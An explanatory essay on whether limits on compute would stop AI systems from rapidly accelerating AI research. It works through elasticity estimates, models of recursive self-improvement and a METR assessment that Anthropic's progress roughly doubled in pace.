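Suppose that compute and thinking have equal weights and both start at 1, so that research effort is also 1. Then thinking increases a thousandfold while compute stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort roughly doubles:

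1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/1,000) ≈ 2.0

With an elasticity of 1, it rises about 32 times:

1^0.5 × 1,000^0.5 ≈ 32

| Elasticity | Research effort with 1,000 times the thinking | Most that unlimited thinking could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 266 | No limit |

If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort, but the limit can be very high. At an elasticity of 0.9, it is 512 times the starting level. So "compute is a bottleneck" could mean that AI researchers would hardly speed up research, or that they would speed it up enormously before reaching the limit.

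### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the labor and compute that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek had bought. Their data runs from 2014 to 2024, though only DeepMind's covers the whole period. It has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of employees, average pay, the rental price of chips and the amount of training compute.

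The method relies on prices. If compute gets cheaper and a company can easily use it in place of people, the company will buy far more compute per employee. If each researcher needs a fixed amount, the mix will stay the same whatever happens to prices. In the formula's terms,

ln(compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, so the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to compute prices, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee. If that estimate is right, thinking and compute are good substitutes, and a fixed supply of chips would not cap what AI researchers could do.

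But perhaps researchers learn little from small experiments and need ones close to the size of the best current models. In that case, the number of these larger experiments a company can afford is what matters. If chips get ten times cheaper while the largest training runs get a hundred times bigger, an experiment at the frontier costs ten times more. The companies in Whitfill and Wu's study devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. If what they were buying was getting cheaper, they were taking advantage of the lower price, but if it was getting more expensive, they were spending more because they couldn't do without it.

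When Whitfill and Wu counted frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

Neither estimate deserves much weight, but there is some reason to prefer the frontier version. Accounting for the size of the largest models changed the estimate completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were all that mattered. However, the data for the frontier version is worse. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could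 be badly wrong.

### Would small experiments be enough?

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks compute is more likely to cap the speed-up at several times today's pace than to prevent any speed-up (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). That would put the elasticity somewhere in the middle of the table.

Much depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If experiments at a thousandth of the frontier's size accurately predicted full-scale results, a company could run a thousand times as many with the same compute. But human researchers would get the same benefit, so in Whitfill and Wu's model this alone doesn't remove the ceiling. To remove it, AI researchers would have to be better than people at predicting full-scale results from small experiments, and keep getting better.

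Some methods, like the transformer, help more at larger scales, so they can look only slightly useful in a small experiment. Davidson gives a hypothetical example using mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. In his example, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. A company whose compute never grew would get only the gain available at its current scale.

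The same problem affects forecasts of an explosion. Many of them depend on a ratio called *r*:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each round of improvement brings the next one sooner, and slows down if *r* is below 1. Past growth in efficiency came while training runs were getting bigger, so it includes gains that would not have appeared on fixed hardware, and estimates of *r* based on it are too high.

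Davidson replies that the error is small if companies compare each year's methods with the previous year's, since compute doesn't grow much in between. In the example where the gain was 3.3 at the new scale, it was still 2.5 at the old one. This is good evidence against the view that scale explains nearly everything. But growth rates depend on logarithms, and ln 2.5 is only about 77 percent of ln 3.3. By those figures, an *r* of 1.2 would drop to about 0.9, and progress would slow down instead of exploding. Whether the correction matters depends on how far above 1 the original estimate was.

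### Models of recursive self-improvement

One of the most careful recent estimates, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is barely above 1. The paper separates how much AI labour a company can run from how much of the research that labour can do. In simpler models, enough poor researchers are equal to a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models.

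In his model, people have to do whatever tasks AI can't. He uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61. At that value, AI systems that could do half of the tasks would increase research effort about sixfold at most, even with unlimited compute to run them. If they could do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold.

An explosion therefore requires two ratios like *r* to exceed 1. The ratio for capability, the share of tasks AI can do, came out at 3.45, and the ratio for efficiency, the work AI does per unit of compute, at 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of his simulations. It occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, so the 49 percent figure mostly reflects that disagreement.

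The figure also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, because Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. A correction like the one in Davidson's example would lower the efficiency ratio from 1.07 to about 0.8.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, studied the feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help find better algorithms. They calculated that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for the loop to sustain its own acceleration. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared was 9 percent. Over ten points, gains of 15 percent per point compound to a fourfold increase in productivity, compared with a 2.4-fold increase at 9 percent.

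By this estimate, AI was speeding up research, but not yet enough for research to keep accelerating without more compute or people. Cunningham and colleagues thought the return had been rising, so they did not rule out crossing the threshold soon. They also listed five inputs whose shortage could weaken the loop: human labour, data, and compute for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers.

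Even a successful intelligence explosion would eventually reach a limit, but nobody knows what that limit is. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode, mentions an estimate from the Chinchilla scaling law in which the ideal brain is the size of a honeybee's and learns for a million years. James Tillman, Davidson's colleague, doubts the estimate, which extrapolates a formula fitted to ordinary training runs far beyond anything anyone has trained.

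### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic provides the closest thing so far to a real trial. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

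The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models gave a ratio of 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

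Much of the acceleration appears only in models that Anthropic had kept internal. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise the same pace as before.

METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

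Outsiders can check very little of this. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including analysis of several bottlenecks. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. The finding that matters most to the bottleneck question therefore has among the least public evidence behind it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took the assessment to mean that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is crossed if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had read only the redacted public version.

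### Did AI cause the speed-up?

A doubling is roughly what one would expect from the help Anthropic's researchers were getting. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as they did before coding agents, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) applied the elasticity formula to a single researcher's job. If coding used to take half of the researcher's time and the elasticity between coding and other work is 1, then eight times the code multiplies output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

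A lack of compute would cancel some of that. Ryan Greenblatt proposed a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the chips available for research. With no extra compute, 2.8 times the labour would speed up progress by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

But Anthropic did have extra compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts that spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Steady growth in compute can't explain why progress got faster, because compute was growing during the earlier period too. But compute for experiments may have grown faster than before. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute to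 match.

If Anthropic's research compute grew along with its labour, AI's own share of the speed-up would be less than half. With Greenblatt's weights, labour accounts for 55 percent of the speed-up when the two grow together, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent. Tadepalli's point is about incentives, so it doesn't show how much research compute Anthropic added. But METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, so his explanation is still possible.

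Reinforcement learning could also explain a speed-up, even if AI systems did none of the research. It began as a small part of training, so developers could increase it much faster than their total compute. Raising it from 1 percent of a training budget to 50 percent is a fiftyfold increase that needs no new chips, but a company can do that only once. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, therefore predicts that the length of task AI can complete, which was growing about tenfold a year, will grow more slowly once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. In April, Epoch AI had also traced an acceleration to reasoning models.

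This probably explains part of what happened in late 2025, when METR credited factors other than AI, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the whole speed-up. Reasoning models first appeared during the earlier period in METR's comparison, so their arrival can't explain why the later period was faster, though a further increase in reinforcement learning could. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began falling faster in 2026, which reinforcement learning wouldn't explain because it comes after pretraining.

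### What a twofold speed-up rules out

Davidson thinks METR's result counts only against the strongest claim about bottlenecks, that more researchers would achieve almost nothing without faster growth in compute. The formula with equal weights shows why. Doubling research effort on fixed compute takes four times as much thinking if the elasticity is 1, and about 4.6 times as much if it is 0.8. No one could use Anthropic's records to distinguish these two cases. Yet a thousand times as much thinking would increase research effort 32-fold if the elasticity is 1, but only 8-fold if it is 0.8. An elasticity near zero would not allow a doubling at all, so it looks unlikely, provided that AI really did cause most of the speed-up.

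Davidson points out that if AI added little research labour, a given amount of effort must have produced more progress than expected, unless hiring or compute for experiments also sped up. He now considers an explosion somewhat more likely, but says it could still go either way. Scale-dependent improvements remain a problem for his optimism, because Anthropic's training runs were still growing during the period METR studied.

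### Limits outside the computer

AI research is unusual because so much of it can be done inside a data centre. An AI researcher can write a program, train a small network and examine the results without waiting for anything except chips. In most other fields, if thinking became abundant, slower parts of the work would soon hold research back.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have built a research programme around this problem. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call advanced AI transformative but argue that the speed at which society changes will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on how fast AI's capabilities improve. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, relays their example from medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They ask whether people could redesign the trials, rather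 than treating them as proof that nothing will change. Neely, who advises organisations, thinks approval chains and procurement rules already hold companies back more than any lack of AI capability.

This argument is about AI's effect on society, so AI systems themselves could still improve very quickly. A new diagnostic model can be better than the old one even if a hospital takes five years to adopt it. But slow institutions can also limit what an AI system learns, because they control much of the data. For example, records of which treatments worked come from hospitals, which have to wait to see whether patients recover.

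Davidson doesn't think a shortage of data or a gap between laboratory and real-world performance would stop an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues take the gap more seriously. They say the narrow abilities that improve AI research could accelerate without the broad ones that most of the economy needs. METR's assessment can't resolve the question because it mostly covers tasks with clear answers. An AI system could become twice as good at training networks every few months and still have to wait ten years to compare patients' ten-year survival after two different operations.
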